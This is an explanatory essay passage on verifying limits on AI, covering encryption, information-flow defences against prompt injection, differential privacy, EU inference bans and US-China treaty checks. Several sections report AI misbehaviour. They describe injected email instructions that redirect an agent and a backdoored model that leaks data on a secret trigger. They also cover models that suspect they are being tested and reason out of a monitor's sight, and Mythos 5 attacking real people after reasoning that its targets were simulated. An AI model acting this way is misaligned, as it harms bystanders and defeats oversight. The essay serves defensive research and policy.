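Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the chip with the data. In a toy version, a client wants a server to add 3 and 4 without learning either number. The client adds a secret 10 to the first and a secret 20 to the second, and sends 13 and 24. The server returns 37, and the client subtracts 30 to get 7. Real schemes can both add and multiply, which is enough to run a language model, at least approximately.

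Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) published an open-source system that runs Meta's Llama 3 on encrypted prompts. In the usual arrangement, as they describe it, the client encrypts the prompt and keeps the secret key. The server holds the weights unencrypted, computes on the encrypted prompt and returns an encrypted result that only the client can decrypt.

Each multiplication uses up some of the encrypted number's capacity for further calculation, which the server has to restore with a slow operation called bootstrapping. Functions such as softmax are harder still because the server can only add and multiply, so it has to approximate them with long polynomials.

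For these reasons the computation is extremely slow, though it is getting faster. Fan and colleagues needed 366 seconds on one H100 to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut this to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

Writing an answer takes much longer, because the model has to run again for every token. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 5.2 minutes per token for the same model on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take about 17 hours, compared with a couple of seconds on the same chip without encryption.

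Published times also vary with who measures them. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reported less than 100 seconds per token, but when *ROSETTA* rebuilt that system in its own software, it took more than eight minutes.

In most such systems the client also has to stay online, because the server cannot read its own output to choose the next token. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, keep the whole process on the server. Running the smallest GPT-2 on an H100, their system takes more than an hour to process the prompt and then about nine minutes per token.

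The encryption keeps the server from reading the prompt, but it does not show that the server ran the right model. Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol, though it may try to learn what the prompt says. A client who suspected the server of cheating would also need a proof that it ran the computation correctly. Because the provider cannot read the prompts, it also cannot screen them for misuse.

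### A key that reveals one result

Sometimes the person who needs the answer should not see the data. A health ministry might want to know how many of a hospital's patients are over 65. With homomorphic encryption the result stays encrypted, and whoever has the secret key to read it could read the patients' records too. *SoK* (2022) explains that functional encryption gives a readable result instead. An authority issues a key for one chosen function, such as this count. Whoever uses that key on the encrypted records learns the count and nothing else about them.

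Functional encryption is almost an ideal limit on data access, but it works only for simple functions. The practical schemes handle sums and quadratic functions, which multiply at most two hidden values together. Researchers have used them to recognize handwritten digits with about 97.5% accuracy in a few seconds. A language model multiplies values repeatedly through dozens of layers, and nobody appears to have run a large one this way. Zalonis, Scheu-Hachtel and Armknecht (2026) are still working on making quadratic functions more efficient. Users would also have to trust the authority that issues the keys, and somebody with keys for several functions might combine the results to learn more than any one of them reveals.

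### What an agent may fetch and send

An agent chooses which data to look at, and the simplest way to limit that choice is a list of permissions, such as read access to one mailbox and no access to the payroll system. But permissions can be too coarse. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. The assistant needs permission both to read mail and to send it. If a stranger has sent the user an email with hidden instructions to forward private messages elsewhere, the assistant might obey without exceeding its permissions. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

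Information-flow rules restrict where data may go after the agent has read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether the data came from a trusted source, and the other lists who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several pieces is labeled trusted only if every piece is, and only people who may read every piece may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one email and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

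Before the agent does anything with consequences, an ordinary program checks the labels. It can require that only trusted data influenced the decision to act, and that everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it. Arguments in the model's output have no effect on this check, because the program reads only the labels.

The first rule alone would make the assistant nearly useless, because once the model had read a stranger's email, all its later decisions would count as untrusted and it could not send anything. FIDES therefore stores the emails under a placeholder name and does not show them to the main model. The main model calls a second, isolated model, which has no tools, to write the summary and store it under another placeholder. The main model then sends the contents of that placeholder to the manager. Instructions in the stranger's email can still spoil the summary but can't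 change who receives it.

For some tasks, the main model needs some information from the mail. If the user asks the assistant to add a calendar event whenever an email requests a meeting, the main model's next step depends on whether there is a request. The isolated model can return yes or no, and the rules can allow this because one word leaves very little room for an attacker's instructions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model. Without the rules, an ordinary agent fell for 152 attacks. With them, no attack succeeded. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

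| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average, the rules cut the ordinary agent's success rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered only 8 points of that. Part of the loss occurred because the model often confused the placeholders. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and newer models would presumably do better still. Other failures were intended, because many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

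The perfect security score warrants some caution because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company would have to label its data without knowing where an attack would come from.

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published a system called CaMeL earlier in 2025. Its main model writes a complete program from the user's request before it receives any outside data. Special software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call. The designers reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. This loss is much smaller than that of FIDES, but the two teams used different models and rules.

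CaMeL is also significantly slower than lighter defenses, partly because its programs are long, according to *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes finer-grained permissions for agents. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticizes CaMeL's use of a form of Python, whose flexible features make it hard to prove in advance where information will go. Work on the general approach has continued with *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), which applies information-flow control to agents that leak private data, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which describes agents and their conversations in a formal language.

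These systems appeal to outside verifiers because ordinary code enforces the rule, and a reviewer can read that code, which nobody can usefully do with a model's weights. But the labels follow only the data itself. If the assistant adds a meeting to a shared calendar, a colleague without permission to read the email can still guess that somebody emailed to ask for one. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such clues, because the agent could then take almost no visible action after reading something private.

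### Which parts of a machine an AI can command

When AI is part of a weapon, the tool of concern may be the trigger. In *AI Verification*, a CSET proposal, Mittelsteadt (2021) asks how an inspector could confirm that AI does not control a military drone's weapons. Reading all of the drone's software would take too long, and no military would allow it.

Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors examine only the drone's weapons release system and whatever sends it commands, which he calls "verification zones". The rest of the drone, including its operating system, could stay secret in "quarantine zones", where inspectors would assume that AI is present. They would then trace the commands that reach the weapons. The drone would pass if all of them come from a human operator through verification zones, and fail if any could come from a quarantine zone.

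The strongest separation is physical. If no wire or other link connects the navigation computer to the weapons, the navigation computer can't fire them. Where the parts have to communicate, a short, simple program could check the messages between them. It might let a navigation AI pass on a target's coordinates but block an order to fire.

Mittelsteadt also suggests checking the critical parts for AI chips, which would reveal less about the design than reading the software. This test was always rough, since an ordinary processor can run a small model, and it is less reliable now that many ordinary processors include circuits for AI.

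A drone could get new software soon after passing inspection. Inspectors could keep a hash of the approved code and check it against the installed code at the next visit, or attach a device that records the faint radio signals the electronics give off and flags changes. This device would resemble Kimpson's current probe and need similar care with its reference recordings.

Current weapons are not built in such separate parts, and Mittelsteadt expects that militaries would have to introduce the changes gradually as they designed new weapons. The inspection could show that the order to fire came from a person's console, but that person might still approve every target that an AI in a quarantine zone recommended.

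## Limiting what can be concluded from data a system already has

An assistant that can read a hospital's pharmacy orders can use them to work out which patients have HIV. Permissions do not prevent this, because the assistant is allowed to open every file it uses. The hospital could withhold the pharmacy orders, but the clinic calendar and the laboratory's bills contain similar clues, and the assistant becomes less useful with each file the hospital withholds.

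Differential privacy is a precisely defined limit on what can be concluded from data, and it can come with a proof that the developer complied. To check most other limits on conclusions, an inspector has to rely on the system's outputs and the owner's stated purpose for it.

### Why a useful database cannot rule out every conclusion

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they could not learn without it. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) proves that no useful database can meet this standard.

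In Dwork's example, a person's exact height is a secret. A database publishes the average height of women of each nationality, and somebody knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact alone reveals little about her height. But anyone who also learns from the database that the Lithuanian average is 5 feet 6 inches can work out that Gross is 5 feet 4. They could do this even if the database had never contained her record, so removing it would not have protected her.

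The general proof follows the same pattern. People learn something from a useful database that they could not have predicted, and there is always some outside fact that is harmless alone but reveals a secret when combined with the database's answer. The people who run the database cannot guard against this because they do not know what each reader already knows. Publishing a slightly inaccurate average does not help much, since the reader still learns Gross's height to within a small error.

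The remark about Gross is contrived, and the proof does not show that such facts are common. But a language model is trained on a large part of the internet, so it can combine a table of averages with far more outside facts than any human reader could.

### Limiting the effect of one record

Dwork proposed a different question. Instead of asking whether a database reveals anything about Gross, its owner should ask how much more it reveals because her record is in it. Differential privacy puts a number on this. Let *M* be a procedure that uses some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ by one record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs *S*,

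Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) in *S*]

The inequality must also hold with *D* and *D*′ swapped. If *ε* (epsilon) is small, the output is almost equally likely with or without the record.

Suppose 42 of a hospital's patients have HIV, and a reader already knows the diagnosis of every patient except Ana. The reader knows of 41 patients with HIV, so if the hospital publishes the exact count, the reader learns that Ana has it too. To get *ε* = 1, the hospital can add a random whole number to the count, chosen so that each step away from zero is *e* times (about 2.7 times) less likely than the one before. It might publish 41, 42 or 44. Any number it publishes is at most *e* times more or less likely than it would be if Ana did not have HIV.

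This limits how far the reader's belief can move. If the reader initially sees a 10% chance that Ana has HIV, the odds are 1 to 9. Evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is at most e^*ε*. With *ε* = 1, the odds can rise to 2.7 to 9, or about 23%. With *ε* = 8, they can rise to 2,981 to 9, or about 99.7%.

| *ε* | Highest belief, starting from 10% | Highest belief, starting from 50% |
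|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 52% |
| 1 | 23% | 73% |
| 2 | 45% | 88% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 99.97% |

The bound holds whatever else the reader knows, a great advantage over removing names. But repeated releases weaken it, because the values of *ε* add up. If the hospital publishes a new noisy count every day at *ε* = 1, the total after eight days is 8, and the reader could be almost certain whether a given patient was counted. A company that advertises "differential privacy" without giving the total *ε* has therefore promised very little.

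Even a small *ε* does not limit what can be concluded from general patterns. If a model can learn from thousands of records that three drugs taken together indicate HIV, it will learn this with or without Ana's record. Anyone who sees her prescriptions can then apply the pattern to her, even if she has never been to that hospital. Differential privacy is designed to allow this, because people train models to learn such patterns. It would therefore not stop the hospital's assistant from working out diagnoses from pharmacy orders.

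### VaultGemma

Developers usually make training private by changing how the model learns from each example. An example normally produces a correction to the weights, which can be large if the example is unusual. In private training, the program first shortens any correction that is longer than a fixed length *C*:

shortened correction = correction × min(1, *C* / length of the correction)

It then adds up the shortened corrections from a batch of examples, adds random noise in proportion to *C*, and uses the resulting average to update the weights. No single example can move the weights very far, and the noise hides most of each example's effect.

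Google's report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that the company trained this way from the start. At its release it was the largest such model with public weights. The guarantee is *ε* ≤ 2 with *δ* ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10, where *δ* is a tiny extra probability added to the right-hand side of the inequality. By the table above, someone who thought a certain passage had a 10% chance of being in the training data could raise that estimate to at most about 45% by studying the model.

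This protection required a lot of computing. Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise, so Google used about half a million sequences of 1,024 tokens in each of 100,000 steps. That is about 53 trillion tokens, or four times the size of the dataset. By the standard formula, the run took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 14 times as much as training each of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, even though those models had almost seven times as many parameters.

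VaultGemma is about as capable as an ordinary model from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11%, compared with 40% for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size and 6% for GPT-2. It also makes more things up than Gemma 3 does. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) gives it an average factual accuracy score of 40% on science topics, against 50% for Gemma 3. Some of the gap is probably due to VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older training methods rather than to privacy.

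Google tested whether VaultGemma had memorized its training data by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, though every ordinary Gemma model sometimes did. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, reports a harder test, using passages that occur at least five times in a large public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. With five tries, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%.

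The guarantee protects one sequence at a time and counts each copy separately, so these results do not contradict it. For a passage with five copies, the total *ε* is 10, which would allow a reader's confidence that the passage was in the training data to rise from 10% to more than 99.9%. *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), explains that the model has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. The guarantee therefore does little to protect a person's address if it appears on five web pages. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data as one unit where the developer knows which data belong to which user, but text from the web rarely comes with that information.

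The choice of unit matters just as much for a treaty. Differential privacy can keep a model from learning a secret that only one document contains, but private training preserves general patterns, such as a dangerous laboratory method that appears in many papers.

### Proving that the training was private

The noise makes a model worse, so a company has a reason to add less than it promised. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* cites a report that one component of Apple's system for collecting data privately was running with the protection switched off. Many people use the product, and outsiders had to take its software apart to find that setting.

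An auditor cannot check the promise by asking the finished model questions. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) proves this using a model with a hidden rule. The model returns its training data if a question contains a message with a valid digital signature, and otherwise answers normally. Only the holder of the secret key can produce such a signature, so an auditor could ask questions for years without triggering the rule. The check also fails if the auditor can submit datasets and inspect the models trained on them. People who download VaultGemma can test it for memorized text, but those tests cannot confirm Google's figure for *ε*.

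The evidence has to come from the training itself. *PAC to the Future* (2026) describes an earlier system, Confidential-DPproof, in which the developer produces a zero-knowledge proof that it trained with the promised protection. But the system has to prove nearly every step of the training. According to Bell and colleagues, this took about 100 hours for a very simple model that classifies images of handwritten digits.

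They cut this to three hours on a laptop for a problem of similar size. Their method works because checking a solution can be easier than finding it. If the training problem is shaped like a bowl, a verifier can confirm that the developer reached the bottom by measuring the slope there, without repeating the training steps. This takes only one calculation for each record in the dataset, plus a check on the noise. The guarantee doesn't carry over to language models, because their training problem has many peaks and valleys.

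For larger models, trusted hardware is much closer to practical use than zero-knowledge proofs. *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, described earlier, reports that repeating sampled steps inside a trusted execution environment added 4.4% to 14.9% to the computing needed for ordinary private training on its language model tasks. Running all the training inside the trusted processor would have taken eight to nine times as long. Zero-knowledge proofs can require more than a thousand times the computing even for models with 10 million parameters.

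Sampling can miss a small amount of tampering. In the paper's tests, tampering with fewer than 50 steps, or less than 1% of the run, gave the trainer little or no benefit and leaked no measurable extra information about the data. The tests covered only three kinds of tampering, so other methods might be more effective. Still, a regulator could realistically require this kind of certificate from a hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records.

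### What language models work out on their own

Differential privacy protects data used in training, but a model can also draw conclusions from text that a user gives it later. For example, someone's online comments about a late tram, a childhood television program and the night shift could give clues to where they live, how old they are and what they do. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) found that language models could infer such personal attributes from ordinary text at a scale that had not been possible before. Neither removing identifying details from the text nor training the models to behave well protected people effectively. The paper also warns of chatbots that draw out personal information by asking harmless-looking questions.

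This is a different danger from memorization. The model might never have seen anything about the person in training, so even a perfect proof that training was private would not protect them.

Researchers have since studied AI agents, which keep notes about their users and learn reusable skills from past work. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) cites one study in which researchers recovered private information from an agent's memory by asking the agent questions, and another on how learned skills can retain sensitive details from earlier conversations. Deleting the original conversation would not necessarily remove what the agent concluded from it. But if the agent has written a conclusion down, an inspector can search for it and permissions can restrict who reads it, as with any other data.

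A model can also infer a fact that its developer removed from the training data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, although no training document named it. Another model saw only the results of individual coin flips and could determine whether the coin was biased. A third saw pairs of numbers, *x* and *f*(*x*), and could define *f* and compute its inverse. None of the models wrote out reasoning before answering.

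These tasks are much easier than reconstructing a weapon design. Each training set consisted almost entirely of evidence for one simple fact, and the researchers found the ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues are evidence against this ability, since they evidently had not rebuilt the removed biology from the remaining text, but those models were small.

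Newer models can do much more reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models mathematics problems without letting them show any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Solving a problem given in the prompt is a different task from combining clues scattered across training documents, but it would be unwise to assume that newer models can't derive a fact just because a weaker one failed to.

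### Conclusions that European law forbids

The EU AI Act bans AI systems from making a few kinds of inference. For example, since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in places of education, except for medical or safety purposes.

Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forbudt brug af AI*, a summary by the Danish government's digital agency, explains that the ban on inferring emotions at work or school applies only if the system uses biometric data, such as a person's voice or facial expression. Joy, sorrow and embarrassment count as emotions, but physical states such as tiredness and pain do not. The agency says the ban exists because AI cannot reliably infer emotions from data and because trying to do so in these settings can lead to surveillance and discrimination.

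These conditions leave a good deal outside the ban. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports that, under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, an employer may not use a webcam or voice recognition to track how its staff feel. But software that judges their mood from the wording of their emails falls outside the ban because it uses no biometric data. A haulage company may also use a camera to detect a tired driver. The same drooping eyelids could suggest boredom, so whether the system is legal may depend on whether it labels the driver tired or bored.

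A second ban covers systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It exempts the labeling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and some police sorting of biometric data. Health is not on the list, and pharmacy orders are not biometric data, so neither ban would apply to the assistant that works out who has HIV. Data protection law might.

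Violating either of the two bans on inference can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the same maximum for a newer ban in the same article of the Act.

Enforcement has started only recently. In Denmark, the digital agency (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) supervises the ban on inferring emotions, and the data protection authority supervises the ban on inferring sensitive traits, according to the agency's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. In September 2026, 19 months after the bans took effect, the agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices. The inspections included the telemarketing industry, where voice-analysis software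 would be an obvious thing to check for.

### What an inspector can see

Suppose a call center uses software that listens to its agents and scores each call. An inspector can read the manual, the sales material and the contract. These documents help because the Act defines an emotion recognition system by its purpose, and a company that sells a "mood score" has more or less admitted that purpose. The inspector can also see what the software outputs, who receives it and what managers do with it.

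If the manual calls the number "call quality", the inspector has to test the software. One way is to have the same agent read the same script twice, once cheerfully and once sadly. If the score changes, the score depends on something very close to mood. If it stays the same, the inspector knows only that it didn't differ between these two recordings. The software might still respond to mood in longer calls, or use mood for something other than the score.

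An intermediate conclusion is harder to find than a final one. A system could estimate that a call-center agent is unhappy and use the estimate to give that agent easier calls, without ever displaying or storing it. An inspector would see only ordinary work schedules. AI models often write out their reasoning before they act, and an inspector could search that text for forbidden conclusions. But GPT-6 Astra's results show how much reasoning a model can now do without writing anything, so finding no forbidden conclusions in the text is only weak evidence that the model drew none.

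A rule about what a system may output or do is much easier to enforce than a rule about what it may conclude, because an inspector doesn't have to establish what the system worked out internally. For example, an inspector could check that a hospital's assistant never names a patient's likely diagnosis and never changes an appointment because of one. Those limits would protect patients from most of the harm that inferring a diagnosis could cause.

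### Building systems that know little about people

Another option is to build a system that knows too little about people to draw conclusions about them. In their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant urged safety researchers to put more effort into AI that does without "human models", meaning models of what people want or of other aspects of how they think or behave. Much AI safety research instead tries to have a system learn human values from what people say, do and approve of.

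One of their arguments is that experts' approval of an AI's plan is weaker evidence that the plan is good if the AI can model what people approve of. Suppose an advanced AI designs a transit system for a new city, and the experts who examine the plan find it convincing. If the AI knows nothing about people, the most likely explanation is that the plan is good. If the AI has a detailed model of what people approve of, it may have produced a plan that is good at winning approval. For the same reason, an AI that can predict what an inspector will check and believe is harder to inspect, even if the inspector has full access to its outputs.

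Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged serious difficulties with the idea. Most of what people want from AI is hard to describe without referring to people. A transit system has to suit its passengers' habits, and somebody would have to specify all of those habits for an AI that knew nothing of them. An AI could also form a model of people without anyone intending it, since almost any data that people produce contains traces of how they think.

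The second difficulty has become much larger since 2019, because today's leading systems are language models, which learn by predicting what people write. O'Brien and colleagues could remove hazardous biology by discarding less than a tenth of their training text, but removing everything that reveals how people think would leave almost nothing. The idea remains plausible for specialized systems, such as one that designs proteins or chips from physical data. An inspector could check a list of such a system's training data, which is far easier than searching the finished model for knowledge of people.

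### Models that conclude they are in a test

Developers do not want a model to work out that it is being tested, because its good behavior in the test may then reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere. The model infers this without being told, from clues such as a company nobody has heard of or a password left conveniently in plain view.

AISI examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in such an evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The model may not have believed this or behaved differently because of it. But because it almost always suspected an evaluation, the results can hardly show how it behaves when it doesn't.

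A mistaken conclusion of this kind can do direct harm. In July 2026, during one of AISI's tests of hacking ability, the earlier model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. An inspector therefore cannot find out which conclusion a model will act on just by asking it.

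Interpretability research tries to read a model's conclusions from the numbers inside it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic applied this research to Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews the record of each audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect awareness of the test to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of its audits, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema objects, Anthropic did not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

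Verifying a limit on conclusions would depend on a low score. A score of 1 means that the tools found no sign that the model was aware of the test, but the model might still have represented the idea in a form that the tools don't detect. The method can therefore provide evidence that a model drew a conclusion, but it can't prove that a model did not. It also requires access to the model's weights, which a developer would not give to a rival government.

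In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but does not forbid it to notice a test. This partly resembles differential privacy, under which a system may use a piece of information as long as the output hardly depends on it. An evaluator can partly check whether the model's behavior stays the same by giving it the same task with and without obvious signs of a test. But the version without the signs is still a test, and a capable model may notice clues that the evaluator missed.

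## Agreeing on limits and enforcing them between rivals

A method for checking a limit is useful only once rival governments have agreed on the limit, let each other check it, and decided what happens to a government that breaks it. The United States and China, which lead in AI, have agreed to talks but not to any limits.

### Why neither side wants to stop first

In a 2025 interview, US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether his country would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable. He was unsure what China would do, asking, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" Even if a deal would benefit both countries, neither can be sure the other will keep it. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls this the assurance dilemma. It is related to the older security dilemma, in which the steps one state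 takes to feel safer make its rival feel less safe, and the rival responds in kind.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of two countries values the outcomes as follows: 3 if both keep a limit, 1 if both race, 4 if it races alone, and 0 if only the other races. Without verification, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 1 instead of 3. Now suppose the other side catches a cheater with probability *q* and starts racing too, which leaves the cheater with 1. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3*q* on average, which is less than the 3 from keeping the limit if *q* is above one-third. But if racing alone were worth 13, because the winner might stay ahead for good, *q* would have to be above five-sixths. Checks therefore have to be more reliable when governments think a lead in AI would be more decisive. They also have to catch a cheater quickly, before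 it has won.

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) expects no slowdown, but argues that the United States can have a national security interest in AI safety without trusting China or slowing down.

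So far the two governments have chosen something closer to this last view. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November. Xinhua's account includes no limits or inspections. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that any such talks are vulnerable to suspicion about intent, access and verification while the two countries compete over chips, military uses and talent.

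### Which agreements the two sides could check

Harack and colleagues, whose report comes from Oxford, tried to find out which agreements would be checkable even under unfavorable conditions. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small data centers with little loss, that algorithms would improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too. These are their ratings:

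| Agreement | Checkable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the giver can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

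The fourth row covers caps on training and rules that chips may run only approved models. Harack and colleagues think governments could make these limits verifiable within a few years by installing special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centers and building one data center that both sides have checked, where programs could examine private data without revealing it. That timeline is optimistic but defensible, since prototypes of several of the parts exist. Today's "no" rating applies to data centers that keep running.

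Limits on weapons are harder to verify than limits on data centers. An inspector can return to the same data center every week, but an army may have thousands of drones that move from place to place. An inspection thorough enough to show how a drone chooses targets would also help an enemy defeat it. Harack and colleagues therefore expect agreements on the detailed behavior of mobile devices in sensitive uses to stay politically difficult, even with the best available methods. Governments that want an early success would do better to start with the measures at the top of the table, which is where the September dialogue and incident channel fit.

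### Who inspects and what they may see

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an essay from AI Frontiers, proposes inspectors who work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centers, question them about their projects and examine the equipment by hand. Banks and nuclear plants already accept similar inspections, and governments could start these without waiting for new technology. But an inspector with enough expertise to recognize a forbidden project could also learn from the permitted ones. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some agreements.

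Rivals have enforced arms control limits by letting inspectors check one narrow fact. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. *If you can't trust then verify* recounts how American inspectors, under that treaty and a later one, spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory and x-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did the equivalent job in Utah. Limits on traffic between server racks work the same way, because the inspector measures how much data passes without reading it.

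Shih and colleagues divide the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treat them as complementary. The right mix depends on which secret needs protecting:

- Model weights are the easiest case, because hashes and sealed machines let a verifier test a model without seeing them.
- Military work is harder. If a treaty exempts it, a government can move a forbidden training run to an army data center, and if a treaty covers it, inspectors come close to war plans. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* suggests starting with how much computing each country's military AI uses, which reveals far less than code or training data. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI data centers away from sensitive sites, so that a visit to one does not become a visit to the other.
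- Customer data belongs to people who are not parties to the treaty. If Chinese and American officials repeat a random sample of a data center's jobs, some hospital's or law firm's questions will pass through the machines. Leaving those customers out of the sample would protect them, but it would also tell a cheater where to hide work.

Rivals can also choose between using an international agency and inspecting each other directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, has a technical body coordinate verification but lets the United States and China keep their own independent means of checking. This duplicates effort, but neither country would stake its security on a finding it could not confirm itself.

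### Where nuclear inspection is a guide and where it is not

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay with James McKeon, Panda (2026) separates two systems that people often confuse when they compare AI limits with nuclear inspection. The IAEA checks activity inside a state to make sure that a civilian nuclear program stays civilian. Arms control treaties let states check each other, for example on how many missiles each has deployed. An agency that checked whether ordinary data centers were training forbidden models would resemble the IAEA, while a deal in which the United States and China each accepted a cap would be arms control.

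AI chips, like uranium, are physical and hard to make, and they pass through few hands on their way to the user. In both nuclear and AI verification, a verifier must establish that a declaration is complete as well as correct. Panda points out that political obstacles have hindered nuclear verification more than technical ones, and expects the same for AI.

Computation leaves no trace on a chip of what was computed, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note. With uranium, by contrast, an inspector can measure how far a state has enriched it, and weapons need much higher enrichment than power plants do.

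The IAEA also knows roughly how much material a first bomb might take, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It aims to detect the loss of that much, and to do so within a month if the material is in its most usable form. Inspectors can estimate a state's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one weapon, and schedule their visits accordingly. Nobody can calculate a breakout time for AI, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. AI inspectors would therefore need to watch almost continuously, or negotiators would have to set the limit so low that detecting a violation a month late did not matter.

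Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that with enough preparation, the difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be about as great as those nuclear arms control has managed. The preparation includes secure ways to inspect hardware and an early, incomplete verification system that governments could extend quickly when they wanted to. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five security agreements, and the differences among them are a warning that a treaty may not provide for inspections. The chemical weapons treaty has an agency with inspectors, while the biological weapons treaty has never had any inspection system.

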